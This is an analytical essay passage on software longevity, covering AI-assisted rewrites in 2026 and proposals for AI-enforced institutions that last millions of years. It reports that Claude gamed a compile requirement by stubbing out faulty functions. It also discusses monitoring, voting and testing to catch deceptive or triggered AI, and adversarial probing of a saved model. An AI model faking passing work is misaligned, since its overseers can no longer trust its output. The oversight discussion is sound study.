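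Few of the people who kept Tornado Cash running wanted to defend it. Validators ran Ethereum for the fees and for its thousands of other uses, which kept the Tornado Cash pools running too. Anyone trying to shut down one contract had to persuade the people running the network or disrupt everything else on it. A rule can therefore last because it runs on infrastructure that people maintain for other reasons.

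The member states could get the same benefit by putting their deposits on a busy public blockchain instead of their own network. The contract would then keep running even if several governments lost interest in the ban. But it would also depend on validators who had never signed the treaty, and who might agree to move the deposits if enough users wanted them back.

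## AI rewrites of large programs in 2026

Much of the old software that governments and banks use has lasted because replacing it was expensive and risky. The IRS took nine years to rewrite about 200,000 lines of assembly code. In 2026, programmers used AI to rewrite much larger programs in weeks or days. If AI could do this for any program, owners would have much less reason to keep old code, and the code of an enforcement system might not last long either.

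### Bun and the Copilot runtime

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. People download it over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes before the program runs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that moving Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could have improved nothing else, so they would never have done it.

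Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One copy of the model translated each file, two more looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

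At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once, and they still needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to tell the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and makes over a million comparisons. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged. After 11 days the new code passed all of them on six platforms, and Sumner merged it. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

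The port introduced 19 known faults, and the team has since repaired them all. In one case, Claude had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests missed this, but some real projects reached the lower limit. But the first Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the new Bun since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed".

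GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store their code, also used AI to port the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the port produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in 14.5 weeks and cost about $120,000 in AI use. GitHub's publicity credited one engineer, Stephen Toub, but teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, though no human read all the new lines.

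Sumner had replaced everything at once. GitHub made the change in 128 steps, with the old and new code working together, while it kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub relied on automated tests and human review. Toub says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

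*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved the software behind its Copilot Cowork assistant from Python to Rust while people were using it. In *Grit*, Chacon reports using agents to rewrite Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Thousands of people have built Git over 20 years, and the new version passes its entire test suite.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Sentry, a software company, converted 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript in 2021. The work took about ten engineers a year and a half and cost an estimated $2–4 million, or $21 to $42 a line. By comparison, AI use cost about 31 cents for each line of Bun's Zig code and 15 cents for each line of GitHub's new Rust code. The AI figures leave out salaries, so they exaggerate the difference, but the difference is too large for that omission to explain. Sentry's conversion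 should also have been easier, because JavaScript and TypeScript are much closer to each other than Zig is to Rust.

### COBOL is a harder case

Bun was five years old when Sumner rewrote it, and he had written the first version himself. If Claude misunderstood part of the program, Sumner or a colleague could explain what that part was for. The new code also follows the old so closely that, according to Sumner, anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. The team therefore kept the knowledge that Naur thought owners lose when the original programmers leave. The owners of many government systems lost that knowledge long ago, and few of those systems have a million ready-made checks.

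Suppliers have long promised to solve this. IBM introduced an AI tool for translating COBOL into Java in 2023. But a count of translated lines does not measure how many accounts the new program has taken over, and the IRS spent much of its nine years on the work that followed translation. Morgan Stanley reported more informative results for its own tool, DevGen.AI, in 2025. The bank said the tool had reviewed nine million lines of old code in about five months and saved 280,000 hours of work. The tool described the old code in plain English, and the bank's programmers used the descriptions to write the replacements.

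In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) relays a story from a May 2026 meeting of software developers about a group that reproduced GNU COBOL, a COBOL compiler, in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. But a new compiler leaves the programs themselves in COBOL, and could help their owners keep them by making them easier to run on modern computers.

None of the rewrites described above replaced COBOL that pays pensions or keeps a bank's ledger. They are strong evidence that AI can translate a large, well-tested program, but weaker evidence that it can translate one nobody understands. The software researcher Arie van Deursen was writing about the second kind of program in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a response to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could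 modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner has since beaten Microsoft's target, translating nearly one and a half million lines a month, so speed is no longer a good reason for doubt. The warning still applies to government and financial systems that lack good tests.

### What a proof leaves open

Tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include, as the limit on Bun's file names showed. A mathematical proof can cover every case within its scope. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some libraries, it first fixed bugs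 it had found.

A proof of this kind establishes only the property that was formally stated. One of Anthropic's examples, involving a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover longer inputs, several threads running at once, or whether the results are correct. A bank's program could be proven memory-safe and still round customers' interest the wrong way.

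Programmers can state and prove stronger properties, including that a new program always gives the same results as an old one. For a system like the IRS's, this could replace years of comparing outputs. But like those comparisons, the proof would not catch mistakes in the old program, and the new one would repeat them. Someone still has to decide what the program should do and write that down precisely. In the case of the weapons ban, AI could prove that the software blocks every shipment above 5 kilograms, but the member states would still have to decide for themselves whether 5 kilograms was the right limit.

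### What does not get cheap

Working out what an old system is for depends partly on reading code, which AI does well, and partly on people. One participant at Fowler's meeting suggested having a model interview a human expert to check a written specification, which helps as long as an expert is still available. Where no tests exist, programmers can create some by running the old system and recording what it does. Those recordings would include the system's mistakes, and somebody would have to distinguish them from odd-looking rules that are there for a reason.

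Owners can avoid the question by copying everything. Fowler explains that his colleagues used to discourage this, partly because old systems fill up with functions nobody needs. A 2014 Standish Group report found that users ignored half of the functions in such systems. But copying has become so cheap that one specialist at the meeting now recommended it as the first step in every migration, with improvements to follow in the new, easier language. This makes sense if the improvements follow. An owner who stops after the first step has replaced all the code but kept every old rule, including those nobody would choose again.

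Moving live data is also slow, and neither Bun nor the Copilot runtime had to migrate decades of customers' accounts. Anyone who disliked the new Bun could keep using the old one. TSB had no such option in 2018, and 19 new faults in a bank's software could do serious harm before anyone fixed them. Some checks also depend on the time of year. The IRS has one peak filing season a year, so running old and new systems side by side through two of them takes at least a year, even if AI writes the new one in a day.

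The third slow part is getting permission. Sumner decided on his own that the new Bun was ready and "pressed the merge button". Replacing the software behind the weapons ban would need the agreement of many governments, some of them hostile to one another. Each government would want to know that the new version treated its factories no worse than the old one had. It might also distrust a million lines of code that no human had read, especially if a company in a rival country had made the model that wrote them. Negotiations over inspecting the new software could easily take longer than the 14.5 weeks GitHub needed to produce its code.

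### Upkeep after the rewrite

Code that is quick to write still needs maintenance. James Shore, a software consultant, argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that writing code faster backfires unless the code also becomes proportionally quicker to maintain. In his model, each month of writing code creates ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in each year after that. A team that starts with no existing code spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years.

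After three years the team adopts an AI tool that doubles its output. If the new code is as easy to maintain as the old, there is still twice as much of it each month, and the gain in useful work disappears after 19 months. If the new code is also twice as hard to maintain, the gain lasts only five months. In general, if output rises by a factor of *k* and the upkeep needed per unit of code changes by a factor of *u*, each month of work creates *ku* times as much upkeep as before. To avoid adding to the burden, the team needs

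ku ≤ 1

so a team that doubles its output must halve the upkeep of each unit. Giving up the tool does not solve the problem. The team immediately loses the extra speed, but the extra code remains.

The figures are rough guesses, as Shore says. The model also describes a team that keeps adding functions to its program. Porting a program adds no functions, so it need not create more upkeep, although Bun did grow to about 780,000 lines. If AI also does the upkeep, finding and repairing faults in half the time, that counts towards the reduction Shore asks for. Bun's team has moved in this direction with a program that feeds unusual inputs to parts of Bun day and night and sends any faults to Claude, which proposes repairs for people to review.

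The danger Shore describes is greatest where people use AI to build a lot of new software quickly. OpenAI reports that three of its engineers, directing AI agents, produced about a million lines of code in five months. Three people probably could not maintain that much code by hand. The members of the weapons ban might do the same by adding a new detection program for every suspicion, since each would take almost no effort to write. After ten years they could have thousands of programs to keep secure and up to date.

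### How long AI-written lines last

If AI agents wrote poor code, programmers should have to change it sooner than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* on 648,959 lines that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. They followed each line from the day the project accepted it until somebody changed it or 2025 ended, and compared AI and human code within the same project.

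By the end, programmers or agents had changed 28.0% of the AI-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones. The hazard of change was 17% lower for AI code (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). These figures weight each accepted contribution equally, regardless of length. When each line was weighted equally instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The choice of weights matters because a few contributions are enormous. In an example from the paper, one contribution adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody changes. Programmers have then changed 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions.

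So the study does not support the fear that AI code is disposable, but it does not show that AI code is better either. As Gurov points out, Rahman and colleagues count a line as ended after any change, so a small correction counts the same as a deletion. Low rates of change can also mean that nobody has found the faults yet. The team looked for signs of this in the reasons for each change. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of changes to AI code and 32.5% of changes to human code, a small difference. The study also covers only code that projects had accepted and follows most of it for well under a year, and the agents of 2025 were weaker than those that rewrote Bun.

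Other researchers have reached different conclusions, and the same team investigated why. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeats the comparison with 88 combinations of measurement choices. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the AI code lasted longer under almost every combination, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, an agent that works with less supervision, the result depended on the method. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed people changing Devin's code sooner when every line was treated as independent. Only three did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, which is no more than chance would produce.

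Neither study measures the cost of upkeep directly, but a 17% lower rate of change is well short of the halving that Shore's rule would require if a team doubled its output. People still made most of the changes to AI-written code, however the researchers counted them. In these projects, at least, AI had taken over much more of the writing than of the upkeep.

That may change as the models improve, and then owners will depend on them. Julien Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* describes a company moving one of its tools to Rust, command by command, with a model writing most of the new code. Danjou can roughly follow the result but could not write it. This is reasonable for a small tool, since another model could probably take over if the first became unavailable. Such dependence would be riskier for the weapons ban. If only AI could maintain the enforcement system, a country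 that controlled the best models could threaten to withdraw them, much as Lloyds could have ended TSB's right to use its computers.

### The replacement rule with cheaper code

The rule for when to replace a system shows how these changes combine. In the invented example that introduced it, the owner kept the old system because replacing it had an expected gain of $240 million and an expected cost of $450 million.

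If writing code makes up 30% of the project's cost and AI makes it free, the price falls from $250 million to $175 million. Adding the $200 million expected damage from a failure brings the total cost to $375 million, still far above the gain, so cheap code alone does little for an owner whose main worry is failure. If AI instead halves the chance of failure, from 40% to 20%, and the price stays the same, the gain rises to $320 million and the total cost falls to $350 million (250 + 100), still slightly more than the gain. With both changes, the total cost falls to $275 million and replacement pays.

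Now let AI do much better, so that the project costs only $50 million and fails 20% of the time. In millions of dollars, the gain and the cost are

0.8 × (30 − 10) / 0.05 = 320

50 + 0.2 × 500 = 150

and the owner should clearly replace the system. But AI that can write a new system so cheaply can probably also help look after the old one. If it cuts the yearly upkeep of the old system from 30 to 12 million and that of the new one from 10 to 4 million, the gain becomes

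0.8 × (12 − 4) / 0.05 = 128

which is less than 150, so the old system stays. The new system would still cost only a third as much to run, but a third of a small bill is not much of a saving. With a project this cheap, replacement pays only if it saves more than about $9.4 million a year.

Even when rewriting is cheap, cheap upkeep can therefore give owners a reason to keep their old software. Faulkender's argument for leaving the IRS's working code alone relies on the same effect. The result depends on the damage from a failed migration, which AI has not changed in this example. If the owner could reverse a failed migration quickly and limit the damage to $300 million, the expected cost would fall to $110 million and replacement would be worthwhile again.

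Ongoing progress in AI can also delay replacement. Suppose upkeep costs are again 30 and 10 million, the chance of failure is 20%, and the project costs $150 million today. Replacing the system now is worth 320 − 250 = 70 million. But if the owner expects the price to fall to $50 million next year, waiting is worth (320 − 150) / 1.05, or about 162 million. The owner should wait, and may face the same choice again a year later. Van Deursen worried that board members would find such waiting tempting. It is sensible only if the price falls and the old system survives until then.

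An owner who keeps an old system because AI has made it cheap to run is better off than one who keeps it for fear of replacing it. In the example, the yearly bill has dropped by 60%. AI that can maintain the old code can probably also change the rules in it, so the owner may be freer to alter what the system does. But owners often reconsider a system only when it becomes expensive or starts to break. If AI kept the weapons ban's original software working for very little money, nothing might prompt the member states for decades to ask whether they still wanted the rules it enforced.

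## The proposal for AI institutions that last millions of years

Some researchers think AI could keep an arrangement in force for millions of years, rather than the decades that cheap upkeep might allow. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case for this. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman posted it in October 2022, a year before Forethought published it. No digital system has run for even a hundred years, so their case rests on reasoning about what AI would make possible. Old software provides evidence on only some steps of that reasoning.

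### From stored values to a dominant institution

A written treaty records little of what its drafters thought. People still read the Bible, but nobody can ask its writers about technologies they never saw. Forethought argues that AGI would remove this limit, because people could store a whole mind instead of a text. Before a weapons ban took effect, for example, its member states could question an AI about borderline cases for years, until its answers satisfied them, and then save it. A century later, their successors could start it up again and ask whether a new device counted as a weapon. The saved AI would be data, so the members could copy it exactly and keep the copies in many countries.

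Someone must then act on the answers. Institutions now depend on officials and soldiers, who have their own wishes and sometimes refuse orders or stage coups. Aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably pursue the intended goal, could do all this work and produce the energy and goods the institution needs. Nobody knew how to guarantee alignment in 2022, and developers' methods are still imperfect.

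But the three researchers think the founders would only need to solve an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough. An institution that could forbid rival AI systems could also use slow and expensive methods to check its own. And an AI enforcing a weapons ban would not have to settle every borderline case as its founders would, as long as it stopped all flagrant violations and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

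An aligned AI might still drift, because it has to keep learning about the world, and learning could change its goals. To prevent this, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state, and start a fresh copy of the original for each important decision. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. AI systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. For example, a system that had spent months on a design would need approval from copies that had spent much less time on it. If a question kept making the copies disagree or doubt the institution's principles, the institution could stop its AI systems from considering it. In the extreme, it could stop all research in philosophy, or all technological progress.

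To deal with outsiders, the three researchers assume a dominant institution, one whose military and economic power nobody can contest. It could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting hardware that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. One watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about six times world output. Forethought notes that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, so ten years later the annual cost would be between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion. The researchers expect that much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

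Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the steps on storing values and resisting outsiders "solid", but are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since that would not require any growth or progress. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens, though they are more confident in saying the chance is at least 20%. These are judgments about feasibility, and the three acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to create an institution they could not change later.

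### How copies protect data

The claim about storage is the easiest to check with numbers. A bit is a single 0 or 1. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 0.001 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other copies, and the institution restores any failed copy at the end of the year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

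That is about 3 times in a million. With five copies, at least three must fail:

10 × 0.001³ × 0.999² + 5 × 0.001⁴ × 0.999 + 0.001⁵ ≈ 0.00000001

or about once in 100 million. Each further pair of copies makes failure nearly 300 times rarer. A large AI model might take up ten trillion bits. With 17 copies of it, the chance that the majority would get even one bit wrong at any time in a million years is about 1 in 4,000.

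Engineers can do better than simple copying. Under certain assumptions, a theorem about noisy channels shows that a well-designed code can make errors as rare as one likes while increasing storage by only a small constant factor. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

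These results depend on a very efficient kind of upkeep, in which somebody compares the copies and repairs the bad ones. If nobody did this for a thousand years, the majority of the 17 copies would be wrong for more than a quarter of the bits. Finnveden noted in an online discussion of the proposal that error correction does not help if an entire hard drive loses its magnetism. Keeping data for a billion years would require either a storage material that does not age or repeated copying onto new devices, which takes factories, power and a working institution.

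### A fault in every copy

The calculation also assumed that the copies fail independently. Forethought thinks this is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer, so it would spread the copies around the world.

Keeping the copies far apart does not protect against a design flaw, because every copy has the flaw from the start. The result can be a common-mode failure, as when the deletion of a shared library froze all 587 Parity wallets at once. Suppose that each copy still fails with probability 0.001, but that one failure in a hundred comes from a flaw they all share. All five copies then fail together with probability 0.00001, so the majority fails about 1,000 times as often as it would if failures were independent. Using fifty copies instead of five would barely reduce that risk.

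The same limit applies when copies of an AI vote. If the judges of the weapons ban all came from one saved model, and that model had misunderstood a class of chemicals, they would all give the same wrong answer. Forethought recommends using voting only to guard against drift that is effectively random, and relies on testing for the rest. It argues that testers at least as capable as the AI they test will notice anything that might reveal the test to it. This is a good reason to expect testing to catch deliberate deception, but a weaker reason to expect it to catch an honest mistake, because testers that are copies of the tested AI may make the same one.

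Testers also cannot try every input in advance. For example, an AI could behave well until it saw the factors of a certain very large number, which are easy to recognise but which testers cannot calculate. Forethought proposes supervising an AI closely whenever something unprecedented appears, and examining its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

The founders could reduce shared flaws by building several AI systems of different designs, just as they might require two signatures based on different mathematics. But different designs would probably interpret the ban differently, and disputes between them could weaken it. Forethought therefore leans towards a central interpreter. It concedes that this creates a single point of failure, which it would counter by having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone acts. On defence, it is most uncertain about computer security,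 because an attack on a very centralised system might cause damage worldwide. Such an attack could exploit a broken signature algorithm.

### One chance in ten million

For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution with a constant hazard would need

h = −ln(0.9) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million a year. The agencies on GAO's 2019 list replaced their worst systems at a rate roughly 600,000 times as high. They did so on purpose, however, and the proposed institution would have no owner who wanted to replace it.

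Natural disasters alone could exceed the permitted hazard. Forethought cites Ord's estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation, or permanently preventing its recovery, this century. That is 1 in a million per year, ten times the permitted hazard, and would leave only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. The institution would therefore have to be much hardier than humanity is now, and Forethought argues that it would be. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AI systems with nuclear power do not need. Biological pandemics would not affect them either. This seems plausible for the computers, provided that the mines, factories and repair machines they depend on also keep working through several years of darkness.

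Nobody could confirm such a low hazard by waiting. An institution would have to run for about 30 million years without failing before an observer could be 95% confident that its hazard was below 1 in 10 million a year. After a thousand years without failure, the observer could conclude only that the hazard was probably below 0.3% a year. Engineers could simulate many more years, but the simulations would include only the attacks and accidents they had thought of. Confidence that an institution would last a million years would have to come mostly from understanding its design, and copying cannot correct a design flaw that was overlooked.

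### Whether an eternal mind would rot

To enforce anything, the institution needs more than stored values. It needs sensors, factories and programs that work together while the world around them changes. Forethought recognises that an AI may change because of what it learns, even when its computer stores and processes everything correctly. Hanson's hypothesis, from Overcoming Bias, implies that such changes would also make the AI more fragile. He objects that people who imagine an eternal mind that can improve itself and preserve its values for ever have not thought enough about rot. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) adds that a thing can be immortal without having stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and software does not die but "consistently rots".

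Lemire, by contrast, sees no reason why an AI could not be practically immortal, and expects older AI systems to be better than younger ones at most things. But the AI he has in mind keeps learning and expanding. An enforcement system could survive by changing, as Linux has, and end up enforcing something its founders never intended. Even if Lemire is right, his argument is a better reason to expect the system to last than to expect its original rules to.

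The institution could prevent the changes that would otherwise force it to adapt. A rich enough institution could, for example, keep making the Bendix computer that Parnas's 1960 program needs. Hanson's account allows for this, since he accepts that people can keep a car or a building in nearly original condition indefinitely if they spend enough on replacing its parts. But the institution would also have to stop outsiders' research, because a better AI developed elsewhere might outwit it and a new way of making the banned weapon might escape its sensors. Few governments would sign a weapons treaty that required this. If the institution froze technology before it was able to leave Earth, it would also end when the planet became uninhabitable, though that is more than a million years away.

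If the institution allows change, resets are its best protection, because a judge that starts afresh for each case does not accumulate adaptations. Hanson has suggested a similar remedy for emulated human minds. He guesses that they would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and would be replaced by copies of new scans of young people.

The adaptations still have to be stored somewhere. A judge saved in 2035 and started in 2535 would need to learn five centuries of science and history before ruling on a new device, and another part of the institution would have to prepare the briefing. Forethought suggests giving different summaries to different copies and comparing their conclusions. That should catch a slanted summary, but not a mistake found in all the records. The judge would stay as it was in 2035, but the archives, categories and procedures around it would keep ageing.

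Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts Forethought's claims about error correction. It argues that a digital regime could work indefinitely because operating systems behave consistently when their owners replace the hardware. But operating systems do this only because programmers keep writing drivers for new devices. The example is therefore better evidence that upkeep can succeed than that digital systems don't need it.

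AI could do the upkeep, which would solve the problem of experts retiring, and the rewrites of 2026 suggest that this might be cheap. But the AI systems making repairs would have to keep the right goal, or they could change the rule each time they repaired something. And if they were all copies of one model, they would probably overlook the same faults.

Hanson leaves open the possibility that rot can be avoided. He notes that some generalist species have kept their ability to adapt over vast periods, and suspects that this has required a large and continuing evolutionary sacrifice. Artificial systems that do not rot might then be possible but far more expensive than people expect. His objection would then be about cost, and an institution that controlled most of the world's wealth could probably pay more than any software company ever has.

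### Competition between societies

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky discusses lock-in by asking why past rulers who wanted to preserve their societies forever could not do so. They died, and new generations replaced their supporters. They could not see or control everything, natural events such as droughts upset their plans, and many governments wanted to improve society rather than preserve it. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could weaken all these causes of change. Digital people (minds that run on computers) need not age, and whoever controlled their computers could reset a whole simulated society if anything important changed, which Karnofsky calls a scary possibility.

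It is unclear how much the deaths of rulers matter. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and an immortal AI ruler would have to overcome those too.

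Hanson's main criticism of Karnofsky was about competition, since a government with complete control at home can still lose a war. The two discussed this briefly in the comments on Hanson's blog. Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to end competition than the other sources of change, but sees several ways it might. The first country to build very advanced AI could, within months, gain a lead over its rivals equivalent to centuries of scientific progress. The major powers might divide up space and promise not to attack one another, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to conquer. He adds that competition could also lead to a predictable future, in which the most aggressive and hard-working beings take over. He says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning.

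Competition is an especially serious problem for the weapons ban because the members would be rivals from the start. They could avoid this problem by giving the enforcement system enough power to defeat any of them, but then they would have to trust the system more than they had ever trusted one another. Forethought suggests that AI could make this easier, since rivals could jointly design a system that represented a compromise between their goals and give it the means to enforce the deal. Each would still have to be sure that the others had not hidden anything in the system.

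Karnofsky also argues that time favours lock-in. A society that avoids it this century can still choose it in the next, while one that chooses it may never get out. The argument depends on how hard it is to get out. Suppose that an open society has a yearly chance *a* of becoming locked in, and a locked-in society has a yearly chance *b* of opening up again. In the long run, the share of time spent locked in is

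a / (a + b)

If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 1 in 10 million, the share is 99.99%. If *b* is 1%, still much lower than the hazard for the systems on GAO's 2019 list, the share is only 9%. So the passage of time favours lock-in only if the institution already has a very low hazard.

### Lowering the hazard on purpose

An institution would not need that low hazard on its first day. Forethought suggests that its rulers could begin by making it stable for a few decades and use that time to make it stable for a few centuries, adding better technology and settling what they wanted to preserve along the way. If the hazard starts at *h* and halves every *T* years, then the total hazard over all future time is finite:

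hT / ln 2

If an institution's risk of failure starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the yearly risks add up to 0.144 over all time, which gives the institution an 87% chance of never failing. This depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If each halving takes fifty years, the chance drops to 49%. Most of the danger comes in the first century or so.

The hazard of old lines of code falls because programmers leave them alone, so it does not show whether somebody could lower the institution's hazard by continually finding and removing causes of failure.

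The calculation also assumes that the improvement never stops. If a fault common to all the copies left a permanent hazard of 1 in a million a year, the 87% would drop to about 32% over a million years, even as the other risks disappeared. And the gradual approach gives people time to change their minds. If the members of the weapons ban planned to make it unalterable over a hundred years, several generations of governments would have to choose to continue, and any of them could stop.

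### MacAskill's version and later work

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argued that AGI systems could escape biological ageing by copying themselves onto new machines, and that the ideology they served might last as long as civilisation if no rival remained to displace it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that immortality would not bring about the takeover either, and that MacAskill relies mainly on one AI or organisation rapidly overtaking everyone else, which Hanson considers unlikely. Hanson also expects any such power to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

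MacAskill and Hanson also disagree about the remedy. MacAskill describes a paradox in which people may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson fears that a central power strong enough to limit competition to prevent lock-in would itself be the most likely cause of it. The weapons ban would face the same objection, since a body able to search every laboratory for weapons could also search for other things.

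MacAskill returned to the subject in 2025 with *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in the collection *Better Futures*. It makes a weaker claim than the full proposal, which is that early choices can matter for a very long time if they permanently change the odds of later outcomes, even when no single institution enforces them. It also considers other ways that early choices could have lasting effects, such as through rulers who do not die and people who choose the values of new digital beings. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the possibility of lock-in to answer people who think that nothing we do now will have lasting effects except reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe. These essays do not settle whether an enforcement system could keep its hazard low enough, but the weaker claim does not require a hazard near 1 in 10 million.

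Formation Research's suggestions for ending a bad lock-in include adding random noise to the AI's internal numbers, designing the AI to stop working after a set time, and restarting it regularly. Forethought recommends restarts for the opposite purpose, to return an AI to its founders' values. A restart could serve either purpose, depending on whether the AI's opponents can act while it is off and who decides what it restarts as. Planned expiry is closer to existing law, since some statutes lapse unless legislators renew them. If the software enforcing the weapons ban stopped after thirty years unless the members voted to renew it, they would at least have to reconsider the ban, though they might lose it by accident if they were divided.

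### How long AI models last now

AI developers currently retire their models within a few years. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model and complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, 21 months after its release, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The model also changed during that time, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update that made it flatter people excessively.

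Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it. The company has explained that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number offered. So far, commercial AI has shown much less inertia than COBOL. One reason is that customers who do not depend on a model's exact behaviour can often switch to a newer one by changing a name in their settings. An enforcement system that had to give consistent rulings for decades would depend on its model's exact behaviour, so switching would be harder.

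If the AI enforcing the weapons ban were replaced every two years, there would be 500,000 handovers in a million years. For a 90% chance that none of them corrupted the goal, each could have at most about a 1 in 5 million chance of failure. Nobody can measure a present-day model's values nearly that accurately. This strongly supports Forethought's preference for keeping the original system and resetting it rather than relying on a long chain of successors.

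Saving a model is easy by comparison. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. The 405 billion weights of the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, fit on one ordinary hard drive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not oblige the company to keep the models running, and it does not cover what would happen if the company closed.

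Someone who wanted to run the weights in 2075 would need the file, a description of how the numbers fit together, the program that divides text into the pieces the model works with, and the instructions and tools the model originally used. If the weights were encrypted, they would also need the key. The original chips would probably be gone, but a newer computer could imitate them, or an AI could rewrite the software for newer chips. This should be much easier than reviving an old tax system, because running a model is mostly a few kinds of arithmetic repeated on a huge scale.

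The revived model might still not behave exactly as before. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Occasionally this makes the model choose a different word, after which the rest of the answer may differ. The original owners could store a large set of questions with the model's answers. Their successors could then compare the two versions on those questions, as the IRS did with its tax software, but not on any others.

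A model revived exactly as it was saved would know nothing about events after 2025 and would have the same blind spots as on the day it was stored. Anyone who obtained a copy could privately test millions of false shipping records on it until it accepted one, and every other copy would then accept the same record. The members of the weapons ban could fix this only by changing the model they had meant to preserve.
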